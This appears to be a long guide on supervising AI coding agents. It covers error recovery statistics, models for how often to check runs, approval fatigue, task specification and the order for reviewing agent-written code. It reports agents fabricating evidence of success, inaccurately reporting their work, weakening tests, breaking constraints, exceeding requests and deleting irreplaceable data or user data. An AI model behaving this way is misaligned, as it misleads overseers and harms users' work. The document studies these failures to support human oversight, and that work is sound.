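In the median failed run, the decisive error came at step 7 of 27. By about step 12, half of the failed runs could no longer recover, and the first visible sign typically came at about step 16. Half of the failed runs had at most one step in which to recover, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

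Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. This figure may make recovery seem more likely than it is, because it leaves out the runs that failed. Someone watching an agent that has just made a mistake needs to know how often such runs succeed. About 433 successful runs and all 1,184 failed runs contained an error, so 27% of the runs with an error (433 of 1,617) succeeded. Rahman and colleagues measured this share directly in 2,518 runs on software, terminal and science tasks and found that it was 30.5%. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never noticed its first mistake.

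The successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. These last two percentages presumably count only runs that received a signal, since 92% is more than 74%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that acting on a signal matters more than receiving one. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. In many failed runs, the first visible sign came when recovery was no longer possible, so the agent may have had nothing to respond to in time.

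Most failed runs continued long after the agent had any realistic chance of success. Only 18% stopped soon after the point of no recovery. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong problem for a median of 21 further steps, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. The rest mainly repeated the same approach (15%), ran checks that could not change the outcome (28%) or made up evidence of success (15%). Including runs where fabrication was not the main activity, 26% of failed runs contained some made-up evidence of success, usually starting at or after the point of no recovery. A confident completion message at the end of a troubled run is therefore weak evidence that the task is done.

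"No recovery" here means only that the agent did not recover by itself. In the website run, a person could have rescued the work at step 22 by telling the agent to move the files into the repository. The point of no recovery is thus often where the agent begins to need human help, which can still save the work.

These models date from 2025. Current ones fail less often, but it is less clear whether they also recover better. Nanda and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.5 at Meta and found that Opus ignored instructions in fewer runs (13.2%, against 18.7% for Sonnet) but went into repetitive loops in more (3.6%, against 2.2%).

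### A simple model of drift and recovery

A model with two states shows why recovery matters so much. At each step, an agent that is on course has a chance p of leaving it, and an agent that is off course has a chance r of returning. Over a long run, departures and returns must balance, which gives

share of time off course = p / (p + r)

The average episode off course lasts 1/r steps.

| Chance of leaving per step | Chance of returning per step | Time off course | Average episode |
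|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 50% | 50 steps |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 50 steps |
| 2% | 20% | 9% | 5 steps |
| 0.2% | 2% | 9% | 50 steps |

If an agent has only a 2% chance of going off course at each step, but also only a 2% chance of returning at each step once it is off, it spends half its time off course. Raising the chance of returning to 20% cuts this to 9%. Cutting the chance of going off course to 0.2% instead also gives 9%, but each episode off course then lasts ten times as long as it would with the higher chance of returning, so it leaves more work to undo.

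In short runs, the chance of being off course is lower than these long-run averages because agents start on course. In the first case, it is 33% after 27 steps and 49% after 100.

The return chance includes both the agent's own recoveries and those that a person causes. An agent that returns 2% of the time by itself could reach roughly 20% with someone watching closely, and more frequent check-ins have a similar effect. Both take human attention, so two teams with the same drift rate and return chance can spend very different amounts of it.

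The model assumes that an agent's chance of returning stays the same however long it has been off course. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested this assumption by having agents that operate ordinary computer applications take over failed runs at different numbers of steps after the original error. They rescued 48 of 619 runs when they took over immediately after the error, 9 of 320 after 15 steps and none of 180 after 25. Several of these agents were weak, and coding gives clearer feedback than most applications, so the exact numbers won't carry over to coding agents. Still, the decline suggests that early correction is worth more than the model implies.

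Some mistakes cannot be undone. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) calls an operation irreversible if nothing the agent can do at recovery time restores the earlier state. Rahman and colleagues describe one run in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though that directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

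Suppose each step off course has a 0.5% chance of causing such damage. If the agent also has a 2% chance of getting back on course at each step, the episode ends in damage with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20%. If the chance of getting back is 20%, the probability of damage falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 20), or about 2.4%. Faster recovery therefore makes damage less likely as well as saving time, although an agent can still run a single destructive command before anyone can stop it.

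In the model, a return also counts as a clean recovery, but the agent may have left faulty code behind that a later task, or the next round of an outer loop, will build on. The model doesn't include a way to tell which state the agent is in. A run that is off course can contain sensible steps, so one good edit doesn't show that the agent has returned.

### What real sessions show

Benchmarks don't include a developer who can object, so they can't measure how much people correct agents. Tang and colleagues studied this in agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dated between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model extracted episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

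| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Reported its work inaccurately | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.9% |

An episode can appear in more than one row. In 90.5% of episodes, the only consequences were extra effort and lost trust. About 8.5% damaged the code or another part of the system. This damage was nearly always reversible, but in 11 episodes it was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data, and its next plan would have deleted the user accounts again.

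The logs show a resolution for only 9.3% of episodes. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% of cases, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The study cannot show how often agents recover alone, because it included an episode only if the developer objected and so left out every mistake that an agent fixed before anyone complained. Agents corrected themselves in about 20% of the resolved cases involving malformed commands, where the computer usually reports the error at once, which suggests that feedback helps.

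In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often people step in. Their dataset, first released in April 2026, had grown by September to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories. The first release supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions, so the two studies are not independent. In Claude Code sessions, users stepped in on about half of turns, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and pushing back after it had finished in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

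This doesn't mean half of the agent's work was wrong, because Baumann and colleagues also counted it as pushback when a developer changed the requirements midway. Their automatic classifier also agreed with human labels only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Even if the true rate were half as high, developers would still routinely correct the agent, and counts of PRs or review comments would not include those corrections.

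Baumann and colleagues also replayed the agents' edits to see how much of the code survived. In the September data, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit, up from 44.3% in April. People deleted most of the rest before committing. Better models may explain some of the rise, but the sample also more than tripled in size and included a wider mix of agents. The logs omit sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, which inflates the survival rate. The rate also measures acceptance rather than quality. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, possibly because the code was better or because users looked at it less closely.

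### Automating the correction

If software could detect and correct drift, people would have to watch agents less. Meta's Wink does this with a second model that reads the agent's history every few steps. When Wink detects ignored instructions, unrequested changes, a loop or repeated tool failures, it inserts a correction, hidden from the user, into the conversation. If the agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, for example, Wink inserts an instruction to use the copy already in the agent's history. In a sample of runs from before Wink was deployed, Nanda and colleagues found at least one such problem in 29.2%.

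Agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs that needed one correction and in 79.1% of those that needed several. But in a 15-day trial that split Meta's live traffic in half, Wink reduced engineers' interventions per session by only 4.2%.

One reason for the gap is that an agent counted as "recovered" if it made progress and did not repeat the same misbehaviour in the next 15 steps, even if it did not finish the task correctly. Another is that the recovery rates had no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had already recovered before a late correction arrived. In a separate test with a comparison group, Wink lowered the share of checks that found a problem from 18.6% to 15.1%. Some corrections also added work for people by leading the agent to stop and ask the user what to do.

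In a sample of runs that did not recover, 37% of the agents ignored the correction. Nanda and colleagues do not establish why. An inserted correction may be just another instruction in a crowded context, so an agent that has already ignored the user may ignore Wink too. Xu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent correctly explains what went wrong and then carries on as before. If this is common, better advice won't be enough, and the model will have to learn to act on it.

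RIPPLE is their attempt to train this. It divides recovery into three parts, which are deciding to reconsider, diagnosing the error and changing course. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward or penalise all three according to whether the run succeeded. RIPPLE instead judges each part separately and assigns credit by the rule

credit = h × max(A, 0) + (1 − h) × min(A, 0)

Here A measures how much better the run did than other attempts at the same task, and h is 1 if that part of the recovery was sound and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose an agent diagnoses an error correctly but the run fails for another reason, with A at −0.8. The diagnosis then gets a credit of 0 instead of −0.8, so the model doesn't learn to avoid correct diagnoses.

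Xu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B this way, and its scores on four software benchmarks rose by an average of 4.8 points. The gain was 6.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long tasks in real repositories, but only 1.3 on the easier SWE-bench Verified, where it could be due to chance. On a separate set of 800 runs that had gone off course, the model completed every stage of recovery in 59.6% of runs, compared with 41.6% after training on outcomes alone.

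They did not measure how much human correction this saves. The share of unsolved tasks on SWE-bench Pro fell from 49.2% to 42.7%, so if each unsolved task needed one correction, people would make 13% fewer corrections. On SWE-bench Verified, the reduction would be about 5%. The true reduction could well be smaller, because real sessions also include misread requests and changes of mind, which these benchmarks don't contain.

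Both approaches depend on finding the error, which remains difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in only 26.8% of software runs. A much smaller model they trained for this did better. They used it to pick the best of several attempts at the same task, which raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%. Discarding a bad run may sometimes take less work than rescuing it, if the runs have no lasting side effects.

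### Judging whether an agent will recover alone

These findings suggest four things to look at when a run seems to be in trouble.

| Look at | Reason to wait | Reason to step in |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A test or error message will expose the mistake | Nothing will expose it, as with a misread request |
| The next action | It changes in response to the feedback | It repeats the last attempt or repairs something unrelated |
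| Length of the repair | A few steps | Ten or more steps without a new explanation |
| What is at stake | Edits that are easy to undo | Deletions, releases or changes to live data |

The repair thresholds are rough and come from Zhao and colleagues, who found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. The last row matters most, because waiting for an agent to recover makes sense only while its mistakes can still be undone. Xu and colleagues found that the same conditions matter for trained recovery. RIPPLE raised success by 20.4 points when the agent had enough evidence to find the cause and the code was still repairable, but by no more than 5.8 points when either condition was missing.

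Their experiments also suggest how to word a correction. They restarted the same run from the same point and changed only the critique the agent received.

| Critique | Runs that recovered within eight turns |
|---|---|
| Full diagnosis and direction | 62.9% |
| Direction only | 55.4% |
| Full critique, five turns late | 46.0% |
| Evidence only | 44.7% |
| None | 39.8% |
| Wrong direction | 25.6% |

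A model wrote these critiques, so human corrections may work differently. But the results suggest that promptly telling the agent what to do next works better than describing what went wrong. A confident wrong correction also did more harm than no correction, so someone who isn't sure of the cause should ask the agent to check a specific assumption.

In the website run, a person could have noticed at step 6 that the agent checked Git for the current branch and got no result. The agent carried on, and it was unlikely to recover soon because nothing else was likely to expose the mistake until the end. The mistake wasn't an emergency, since the files were easy to move. A short message would probably have been enough to correct it: "Check that you are inside the repository before you write any more pages."

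## Setting the task and choosing when the agent must stop and ask

A few minutes spent writing the task before the agent starts can save much more supervision time, especially if the person also decides when the agent must stop and ask. Perhaps nobody would have needed to watch the website run if the task had told the agent to confirm that it was inside the repository before writing any files.

### A task that the agent can check

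In one session that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer asked for pagination and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. If the whole request was "Add pagination to the orders page," nothing in it would have helped the agent notice its misunderstanding. A checkable version of that request has six parts.

| Part | In this task | Drift it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support staff need to send each other links to a particular page of orders | Misread intent |
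| Files in scope | The orders page and its tests | Scope creep |
| Do not change | The database, the format of the data the server returns, all other pages | Scope creep |
| Acceptance criteria | 25 orders a page, with "next" and "previous" buttons; opening the address of page 3 shows orders 51 to 75 | Misread intent, premature completion |
| Proof | Run the orders tests, including a new one for page 3, and show the output | Premature completion |
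| Stop and ask | The data format has to change, the same test fails three times, or the code contradicts these instructions | Repeated failing actions, false diagnosis |

The purpose and the criteria rule out the scrolling page, because it has no separate address for page 3. The new test should fail on the old code, because otherwise a pass doesn't show that the change worked. The scope only limits what the agent may change, so the person setting the task doesn't need to know which file contains the relevant code.

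An agent can still ignore these lines, and ignoring instructions was the most common problem in Tang and colleagues' data. The harness should therefore enforce any important rule, for example by blocking writes outside the orders directory. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) also suggests halting a run automatically when a change is far bigger than it should be or touches important files outside the task.

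Lasting rules go in the file that the harness loads in every session, often named AGENTS.md. Osmani recommends having the agent add corrections to this file as it receives them, such as a note that one version of an interface is out of date. The file needs pruning because a long one leaves less room in the context for everything else.

### How much to specify

Detailed specifications take time to write, and they can spread a mistake. Suppose a specification for twelve tasks, whether written by a person or by agents, is based on the false assumption that each order has a single delivery address. Agents can meet the criteria for every task while building the mistake into the database, the forms and the invoices, and a reviewer who compares each change with the specification will approve all twelve. With a looser request, the agent might have found in the code that an order can have several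 addresses, but it would also have had to guess about much else.

There is little direct evidence on how much detail to give an agent. Osmani favours a clear specification divided into small tasks but gives no measurements. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 65% said they step in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, which is an argument for more detail. But 38% said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

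A reasonable rule is to be detailed about what only a person knows, such as the purpose, the limits and what users should see. The specification can be brief about what the agent can look up, such as function names and the structure of the data, which a person may also misremember. The agent can check factual claims in the specification against the code before its first edit. It can then take one order through the whole system before starting the other tasks, which would expose the address mistake while there is little to redo.

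Even a careful writer will leave gaps in a task description. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a side panel that shows decisions the agent has made without asking. The panel helped some of the 16 participants notice that they had never specified things they cared about. A person can get some of the same benefit by asking the agent to list in its plan every choice the task left open.

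### Plans, task size and handoff files

Reading a plan is usually the easiest way to catch a misunderstanding. If the plan for the orders page includes "load more orders when the user reaches the bottom", the developer can reject it in seconds.

An experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) supports checking early. In it, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The agents asked for confirmation either only at the end, or at the end and at earlier points chosen by a mathematical model. The extra check-ins cut the average completion time by 13.5%. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when the mistake came midway, but added 4.5% when it came late.

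In the model, these agents get 7% to 12.5% of their steps wrong, probably far more than current coding agents do, so the savings may be smaller in coding. But early mistakes should do the most harm in coding too, because more later work depends on them.

Smaller tasks also limit how much work a mistake can spoil. Osmani advises making each task small enough for one session, with clear criteria for success. "Build the entire dashboard" is too large, while "Add a navigation bar that highlights the current page" is about right. But tasks can also be too small, because each needs its own description and review. If these take at least five minutes per task, twenty tiny tasks take at least 100 minutes before anyone has dealt with a real problem. Each task should at least produce something that a person can judge separately.

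For work that outlasts a session, a July 2026 post on slhck.info, an engineer's blog, recommends handoff files over compaction because the user can read exactly what the next session will receive. The agent writes down the original goal, the work done, the important files, the current state, the next steps and any "undocumented gotchas", such as a test server that needs a restart before it shows new pages. The author keeps these files in the repository and uses each handoff as a check-in and a chance to question an assumption or change direction.

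*Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents that had to switch between unfinished tasks. All seven completed fewer of their main tasks and cost more than when they worked without interruption. In the harness OpenCode, selecting the relevant history and adding a short summary of the task's state raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points. These summaries were automatic, but a handoff file serves the same purpose.

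A handoff file can also pass a false belief to a new session without showing how the agent arrived at it. The file should therefore list what the agent has tested, with the command it used, separately from what it only assumes.

### Where developers want to be asked

Wu and colleagues ran their survey in August and September 2026. About half the respondents used agents daily, and almost two-thirds lived in the United States. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones. They did not aim for a representative sample, and all the answers are self-reported.

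Besides misunderstandings, the main reasons developers stepped in were that the agent took a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or made changes beyond the request (51%). Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to touch a forbidden file (35%) or run a risky command (34%). Yet developers most wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%), and next when instructions are ambiguous (57%). These answers are compatible, since a check-in before changing production code can be worthwhile even if mistakes there are rare.

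People tended to want check-ins where they had seen agents fail. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to stop when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

A rule to stop when instructions are ambiguous works only if the agent detects the ambiguity, and the agent that built the scrolling page may not have. A plan is safer here because it shows the agent's interpretation even when the agent misses the ambiguity.

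Wu and colleagues also found that how much autonomy people gave agents depended much more on the person (27.6% of the variation) than on the kind of work (2.1%). Teams may therefore be leaving decisions about risk to individual habit, and would do better to agree on which changes always require the agent to stop and ask.

### Why approving every action wears attention out

When a harness requires approval for every command, most of the requests should be approved. People who see 97 harmless prompts in a hundred learn that reading them rarely matters, which probably explains why the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. The prompts also take time to read, about 33 minutes for 200 prompts at ten seconds each.

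For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many already adjust their attention to the risk.

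Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about the commands they approve. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be due to chance. Approving a command without close review can be sensible when it is familiar and harmless, but many of these actions were neither. For example, 21% of all respondents often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

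Even an attentive user may be unable to tell from an approval prompt what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

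Approval by plan and approval by risk both ask for fewer decisions.

| Approval by | What the person judges | Attention needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Each command, often as raw text | Grows with the length of the run | People approve out of habit |
| Plan | The approach, before any edits | One decision per task | The agent may depart from the plan, or carry it out with a harmful command |
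| Risk | Only actions that a rule or classifier flags | A few decisions, if the filter works | The filter misses some dangers, and harmless work on the wrong thing |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) described risk-based screening as the only method claimed to offer both few interruptions and high security, and found no product using it. Claude Code's auto mode now does something close to this. Anthropic examined sessions flagged by its safety system and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is only suggestive, because flagged sessions are unusual and people who choose manual approval may do different work.

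Rules that users write for themselves may protect them less than approving each action or having a model review it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment with 113 people in which such rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask" and then approved most of the unauthorised actions when the agent asked.

It is probably best for reviewers to approve plans based on their intent, let a classifier screen ordinary commands, and reserve personal approval for a few irreversible actions.

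### How often to check a long run

An agent can build the wrong thing without doing anything risky, so risk-based approval won't stop it. In a long run, the person also needs to check in regularly, and a short calculation gives a sensible interval. Suppose the agent stops every n steps and each check takes c minutes. At each step, the agent starts to drift from the task with probability p, and every step after that wastes w minutes.

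Checking costs c/n per step. The chance that drift starts within an interval is about pn, and on average it starts halfway through, so it wastes n/2 steps. The expected waste is therefore pn × (n/2) × w per interval, or pwn/2 per step. Together,

cost per step = c/n + pwn/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

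best interval = √(2c/(pw))

If a check takes 2 minutes, drift has a 0.004 chance of starting at each step (1 in 250), and each wasted step loses 0.4 minutes, the best interval between checks is √(4/0.0016), or 50 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, over 500 steps | Expected waste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 min | 4 min | 104 min |
| 25 | 40 min | 10 min | 50 min |
| 50 | 20 min | 20 min | 40 min |
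| 100 | 10 min | 40 min | 50 min |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only a quarter, so rough estimates are enough. A team can estimate p from its logs. For example, eight episodes of drift in 2,000 steps give p = 0.004.

Engineers have long used the same formula to decide how often a supercomputer should save its work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives it as √(2Cμ), where C is the time needed to save and μ is the average time between errors. Measured in steps, C is 2/0.4, or 5, and μ is 250, so the formula again gives an interval of 50 steps.

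The formula assumes that drift persists until someone checks, and that the check finds it. If an agent usually recovers on its own within five steps, regular checks save little and should be less frequent. The formula also assumes that pn is small. Here pn is 0.2, and an exact calculation gives 4.8 wasted steps per interval instead of 5, so the error is minor.

Other changes to the assumptions matter more:

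- If the person throws away everything since the last check, including the sound steps, the expected waste doubles and the best interval falls to √(c/(pw)), or about 35 steps. Aupy and colleagues count losses this way for errors that only a check can reveal.
- The example treats a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the person's. Someone who values their own time four times as highly should set w to 0.1, which lengthens the interval to 100 steps.
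- Only the fixed part of a check should count towards c, such as the time needed to recall the task. Reading time that grows in proportion to the number of steps adds the same cost per step at any interval.

The first check should come earlier than the formula suggests, because decisive mistakes tend to happen early, as they did in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues traced. The formula also doesn't suit irreversible actions, which need a check-in just before them, however recently someone last reviewed the work.

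### The cost of switching between agents

People often start a second agent because waiting for the first feels wasteful. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but this felt like lost time. Eleven switched to other work, which broke up their attention and made it harder to resume the task.

For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents, most commonly three at once. They failed to notice agents waiting for an answer, lost track of which session was doing what, and struggled to resume their work after an interruption.

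Switching between tasks increases the fixed time each check takes. If recalling a task after working on others takes six minutes, c rises from 2 minutes to 8. The best interval then doubles to 100 steps, and the combined time lost to checking and waste also doubles. If each step takes 0.4 minutes, every agent needs 8 minutes of attention for each 40 minutes of work, compared with 4 minutes for an agent running alone. Six agents would fill the person's day with check-ins, even with perfect timing and nothing to correct.

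Long and colleagues built a tool that shows how tasks depend on one another, keeps a log for each agent and displays which one needs attention. The user still has to judge whether the agent is right. In a test on short coding tasks, 16 developers completed work at a 63% higher rate with the tool and supervised one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

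### Making each check quicker

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second problem. It reports interviews with 12 experienced users, most of whom reviewed a run only after it had finished. The users doubted the summaries agents wrote of their own work and found it hard to trace an error to its cause. When an agent made a mistake, they had to either let it spread or restart and lose sound work.

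The researchers' tool, VibeTrace, displays a run as a graph of actions, with failures in red. The user can return to an earlier step and continue from there on a new branch, keeping everything before it. One user had an agent build an app that suggests meals, but disliked the visual style it chose. The user went back to the point just before coding began and told the agent to agree on the design first. VibeTrace saved this correction as a reusable instruction, and in a later project the agent asked about the design before building anything.

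In a test of the display, 20 people answered questions about ten recorded runs, half shown in VibeTrace and half in OpenCode's ordinary logs. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 with the logs. If real checks became faster in the same proportion, c would fall from 2 minutes to 0.88 and the best interval from 50 steps to 33. Checking time and waste together would fall by a third. But these were multiple-choice questions about a known run, whereas someone checking a live agent first has to discover whether anything is wrong.

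The evidence for saved corrections is weaker. Yan and colleagues let an agent learn from 30 benchmark tasks and tested it on 20 others, five times each. It succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts, up from 65, and its running cost fell by 15.5%. However, a script generated the feedback from the benchmark's grading of each attempt, which a developer wouldn't have. Eight expert users found VibeTrace easy to use, but the study did not measure whether it helped them steer live agents.

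### A check-in policy and signs that it is failing

For the twelve-task orders project, a developer could approve the plan and then look at the first order to pass through the whole system. After that, the agent would stop at the end of each task or after about 50 steps, whichever came first. It would also stop before changing the live database, after the same test failed three times, or when it reached its time limit. For the pagination task alone, the developer may only need to look at the plan and review the result.

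| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about things it could find in the code | The stopping conditions are too broad | Limit them to decisions that only a person can make |
| Almost every check-in ends in approval | The checks are too frequent, or the person has stopped reading | Lengthen the interval, and ask for test output instead of a summary |
| The person keeps making the same correction | It exists only in old conversations | Add it to AGENTS.md, or enforce it in the harness |
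| Check-ins often uncover long stretches of wasted work | The plan was unclear, or drift is more common than estimated | Review plans more closely, and recalculate the interval |
| Tasks meet their criteria but users can't use the result | The mistake is in the specification | Return to the purpose before correcting any code |

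## Reading a change that an agent has written

Clear criteria and well-timed check-ins improve what an agent delivers, but a team may still decide that a person needs to read the change. The order in which the reviewer reads the code then matters, because reviewers often lose focus before they finish.

### Why agent-written code takes so long to check

Colleagues who write code by hand can usually say why each part is there. When an agent writes it, perhaps nobody can, and the reviewer has to work out the reasons from the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports a survey in which 49% of respondents said code authors were unable to explain a change more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. About 240 to 320 people answered each of the survey's before-and-after questions. According to an August 2026 post on threedots.tech, a software engineering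 blog, people who write code come across edge cases that someone who only reads it may never think of.

Fuller pull request (PR) descriptions haven't stopped reviewers from spending extra time on poorly explained changes. In *Level Up!*, 47% of respondents said PR descriptions without the necessary context had become rarer, and 20% said they had become more common. Yet 42% said they spent extra time on poorly explained PRs more often than before, and 25% said less often. An agent can describe everything it changed without giving the reason for the change, which reviewers need.

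The code also looks competent. Clumsy code from a person can signal careless thinking, but an agent writes tidy code whether or not its assumptions are right. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 158 of them described AI-written PRs as harder to approve than human-written ones. Of those 158, 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project. One interviewee in *Level Up!* described an agent's fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way most people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

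The size of a change often adds to the work of reviewing it, though this depends on the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent PRs from public Python projects with the same number of human ones. Claude Code and Devin changed more lines than people did, Copilot changed fewer, and Cursor and Codex changed about as many. The agent PRs were no more likely than the human ones to introduce bugs. Merged agent code may therefore be no worse than human code but still harder to check, because the reviewer has less information about it.

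### What to read first

A sensible order starts with what somebody asked for and ends with the code that can do the least harm.

1. Read the request in the requester's own words, and check that the change addresses it.
2. Read the acceptance criteria and note how each could fail, before looking at any code.
3. Read the tests, starting with changes to existing ones, and check whether the agent weakened any.
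4. Read changes to interfaces and stored data, because other programs depend on them and they are hard to undo after release.
5. Follow the risky paths, such as payments, permissions, deletions and anything that can fail halfway.
6. Skim the rest.

A reviewer should read the criteria before the code because some faults can't be recognized without them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test in which the planted bugs violated only domain rules. One function, for example, divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the rule required the actual number of days. AI reviewers that didn't have the rules caught some of these bugs every time but never caught others. The experiment used only a handful of functions and tested models rather than people, but a person who doesn't know the rule is likely to miss the same faults.

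An agent can weaken a test by deleting or skipping it, changing the expected result, loosening the comparison or replacing the component under test with a stand-in. Some of these edits are legitimate, since the request may have changed what the software should do. The reviewer can quickly check by running the old tests, where they still run, on the new code. Each failure points to behaviour that changed, and the reviewer can ask whether the request called for it.

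GitHub lists files alphabetically, which often puts the tests near the end. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites an experiment that predates today's coding agents, in which 106 people reviewed code with planted bugs. They were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. In the paper's own data from 330,343 PRs, each extra file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files lowered them by about 60%.

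A file's position seems to have a smaller effect on quality. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, and PR size may explain some of that difference, since only large PRs have a thirtieth file. Still, choosing a better order takes almost no effort.

### Forty minutes with a 300-line change

Suppose support staff need to refund single items from an order. The acceptance criteria are that refunds never exceed what the customer paid, that a repeated request never pays out twice, and that the system records who issued each refund. Every request to the payment company carries a number, so the company can recognise and ignore a repeat.

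The agent changes 300 lines in nine files. All the tests pass, and the summary reads "Adds item refunds with safe retries."

| Minutes | What the reviewer reads | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The request, the list of files and the automatic checks | The change has one purpose, and every file has a clear link to refunds |
| 2–5 | The acceptance criteria | A request could repeat after a second click or after a lost reply |
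| 5–13 | 90 lines of tests | New tests cover the limit, the staff record and the second click; an old test now accepts any request number on a retry |
| 13–18 | 40 lines of interface and data changes | One new table, and no change to existing data |
| 18–30 | 60 lines that contact the payment company | Every retry creates a new request number |
| 30–36 | 110 lines of forms and labels | One confusing button label |
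| 36–40 | Nothing new | The reviewer writes the comments |

If the payment company pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the code retries the refund under a new number and the customer receives the money twice. The old test would have caught this because it required a retry to reuse the original number. By minute 18, the reviewer knows what to look for in the payment code. If they had read the files in alphabetical order, they might have read the forms first and the loosened test last.

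The repair affects only a few lines, so it makes sense to finish reading and send all the comments together. The main comment could be: "Use one request number for every attempt at the same refund, and restore the test that required it." If the fault were in the structure of the stored data, the reviewer should stop reading there, because the agent would probably have to rewrite much of the rest of the change.

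The times are only illustrative. There seems to be no recent measurement of how fast people can read agent-written code and still find its faults. Reading rates from older inspection studies may not apply here, because those studies used human-written code. A team can get a better estimate by timing its own reviews and recording which faults it finds later.

### When to send a change back unread

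The first two minutes are enough to identify some changes that aren't worth reading yet. A reviewer should return a change without reading the code if:

- the automatic checks fail;
- it has no stated purpose or acceptance criteria;
- it combines unrelated tasks or touches files outside its scope;
- the description mentions work that the diff doesn't contain;
- nobody can answer questions about it.

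In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a main reason to stop reviewing an AI-written PR, twice the share who named it for human-written PRs. About 47% named missing or weak tests for both AI-written and human-written PRs.

Suppose three PRs in ten have one of these problems, a full reading takes 40 minutes, and a second reading takes 20. Reading all ten and then rereading the three takes 460 minutes. If the reviewer instead returns the three after two minutes each and reads them only once they are ready, the total is 406 minutes. That saves only 12%, but returning PRs early also gives authors a reason to check their work before they submit it. The reviewer should name the missing item so that the author can pass the request straight to the agent.

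### Fatigue and thinner comments

Reviewers say the work has become more tiring. In *Level Up!*, 56% of respondents agreed that review drained them more than before AI, and 24% disagreed. Also, 47% said they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. These answers come from one company and rely on memory, but review records also suggest that people comment less.

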